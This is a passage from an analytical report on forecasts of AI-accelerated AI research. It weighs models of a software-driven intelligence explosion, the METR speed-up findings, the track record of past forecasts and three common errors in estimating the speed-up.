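To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes just under half of the trend to better software and the rest to computing power. This gives a capability figure of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

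Both central estimates are above 1, but the margin for error on efficiency is very small. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He warns against reading this as a 49 per cent probability, because the data are noisy and describe the past. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of cases, and its growth rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. Published estimates of that rate range from 9 per cent to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

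Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that a software-driven explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The model also always leaves some tasks to people, and if AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, it counts this only as greater efficiency. These last two simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

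### Superintelligence within a year

After METR published its findings on Anthropic, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. AI has already made researchers much faster, their work produces better AI, and better AI should make them faster still.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. In the example, progress already runs at twice its old pace, and each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the pace again. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks, so seven years' worth arrive within 12 months. If each year's worth raises the pace by only 20 per cent, about 2.2 years' worth arrive in the same time, compared with two if the pace stays constant. The forecast therefore depends on how much each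 improvement in AI adds to the pace, and one year of data at one company gives a poor estimate of that.

Lifland and colleagues reach similar dates by several methods. They forecast when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending the growth in the labour multiplier reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. Selecting the runs of their own model that match METR's findings gives February 2027. All the forecasters in the group now think a company will probably reach this point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

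Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback into three stages and considers how METR's findings affect each. More capable AI now supplies much more research labour than Davidson had expected, which greatly strengthens the first stage. The findings also make the last stage, in which research effort improves AI, look a little stronger.

The estimates give the least information about the middle stage, in which labour becomes research effort. A doubled pace is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps, but a shortage of experiment compute could still stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. Progress could also slow if important methods work only in larger training runs. METR saw no sign that serious bottlenecks would arise in the next 12 months, but was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.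 Davidson thinks the evidence favours acceleration but leaves either outcome possible.

There are two further objections. If extra chips for experiments caused part of the speed-up, as Tadepalli argues, repeating the speed-up will require adding more chips again. Some of the acceleration also had causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress for a while without starting a feedback loop.

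These objections make a year look too short for a central forecast, but they do not rule it out. The extrapolation holds only if r stays above 1 while the labour multiplier rises far beyond anything measured so far, and the published estimates suggest roughly even odds that r is above 1 at all.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters who study this question closely have recently underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. In August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The project's forecasters now think Anthropic has reached that level, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario of very fast progress that the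 group published in 2025.

Greenblatt's error was probably in the labour multiplier rather than the formula. Under his method, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 corresponds to a multiplier of 1.4 to 2, which includes his April guess of 1.55, while a 1.7-fold speed-up requires a multiplier of 3.7. A forecaster could have judged the bottlenecks correctly and still been badly wrong about how useful AI would become to researchers.

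Equally recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced AI systems able to do eight-hour tasks half the time by that August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. An *AI 2027* forecaster commented on the blog Second Thoughts that the pace of progress in February 2026 was 17 per cent slower than the scenario had predicted. The same scenario went from too fast to too slow within nine months.

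Also in February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions and gave late 2032 as the median date for AI to do more than 99 per cent of AI research. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts are about five years earlier. Such large revisions are a reason to give wide ranges and not to treat the latest revision as final.

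*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI would gain as much effective compute in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in general forecasting competitions. Such a gain would be a threefold acceleration in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. The experts' median probability was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

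Neither group has been proved wrong yet. Two years at twice the old pace would bring four years' worth of progress, so the pace would have to double again in the second year to reach the six that a threefold acceleration requires. METR's measurement of Anthropic also used a later baseline and a different scale. But the chance of a threefold acceleration now looks considerably higher than 8 per cent, and probably higher than 20 per cent.

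The participants also estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration if AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, reaching 20.5 per cent. Both groups therefore thought that a threefold acceleration would be unlikely even if AI became an excellent researcher. Later evidence shows that AI can speed up research before it reaches that level, since people at Anthropic still choose the problems and check the results.

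The sample was tiny, and some participants seem to have understood the definition differently. But a larger record suggests the same thing. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three well-known benchmarks.

### Three common errors

**Treating time saved as progress.** Forecasters make this mistake if they use a figure for hours saved or code written as the overall speed-up. In the worked example, even if labour really is multiplied by 10, the overall speed-up is only 2.7. People also make the reverse mistake of treating faster progress as time saved. Lifland and colleagues warn that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, which by Greenblatt's formula would make progress only 1.2 times as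 fast.

**Counting the same limit twice.** A forecaster who makes two reductions for the same reason is counting one limit twice. Suppose a forecaster reduces a labour multiplier of 10 to an algorithmic speed-up of 3.5 because experiments need chips, then applies Amdahl's law because researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, and gets 1.6. The exponent used in the first reduction had already allowed for that waiting. Published values of r can cause the same problem, since Davidson and Houlden's figure already includes a reduction for limited experiment compute. Measured speed-ups can cause it too. METR's figure includes any delays from human review at Anthropic, so a forecaster who starts from it should subtract only new delays.

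**Holding compute fixed when companies would buy more** is an error that shows up when a forecast predicts a growing pile of untested ideas but no change in chip spending. If labour becomes ten times as productive, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable. Doubling experiment compute would raise the speed-up in the worked example from 2.7 to 3.6, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 7. A tenfold increase is unrealistic in a single year when every leading company is competing for the same chips. A forecaster should also say where the extra chips would come from, because taking them from training runs would slow the third of progress that comes from making those runs larger.
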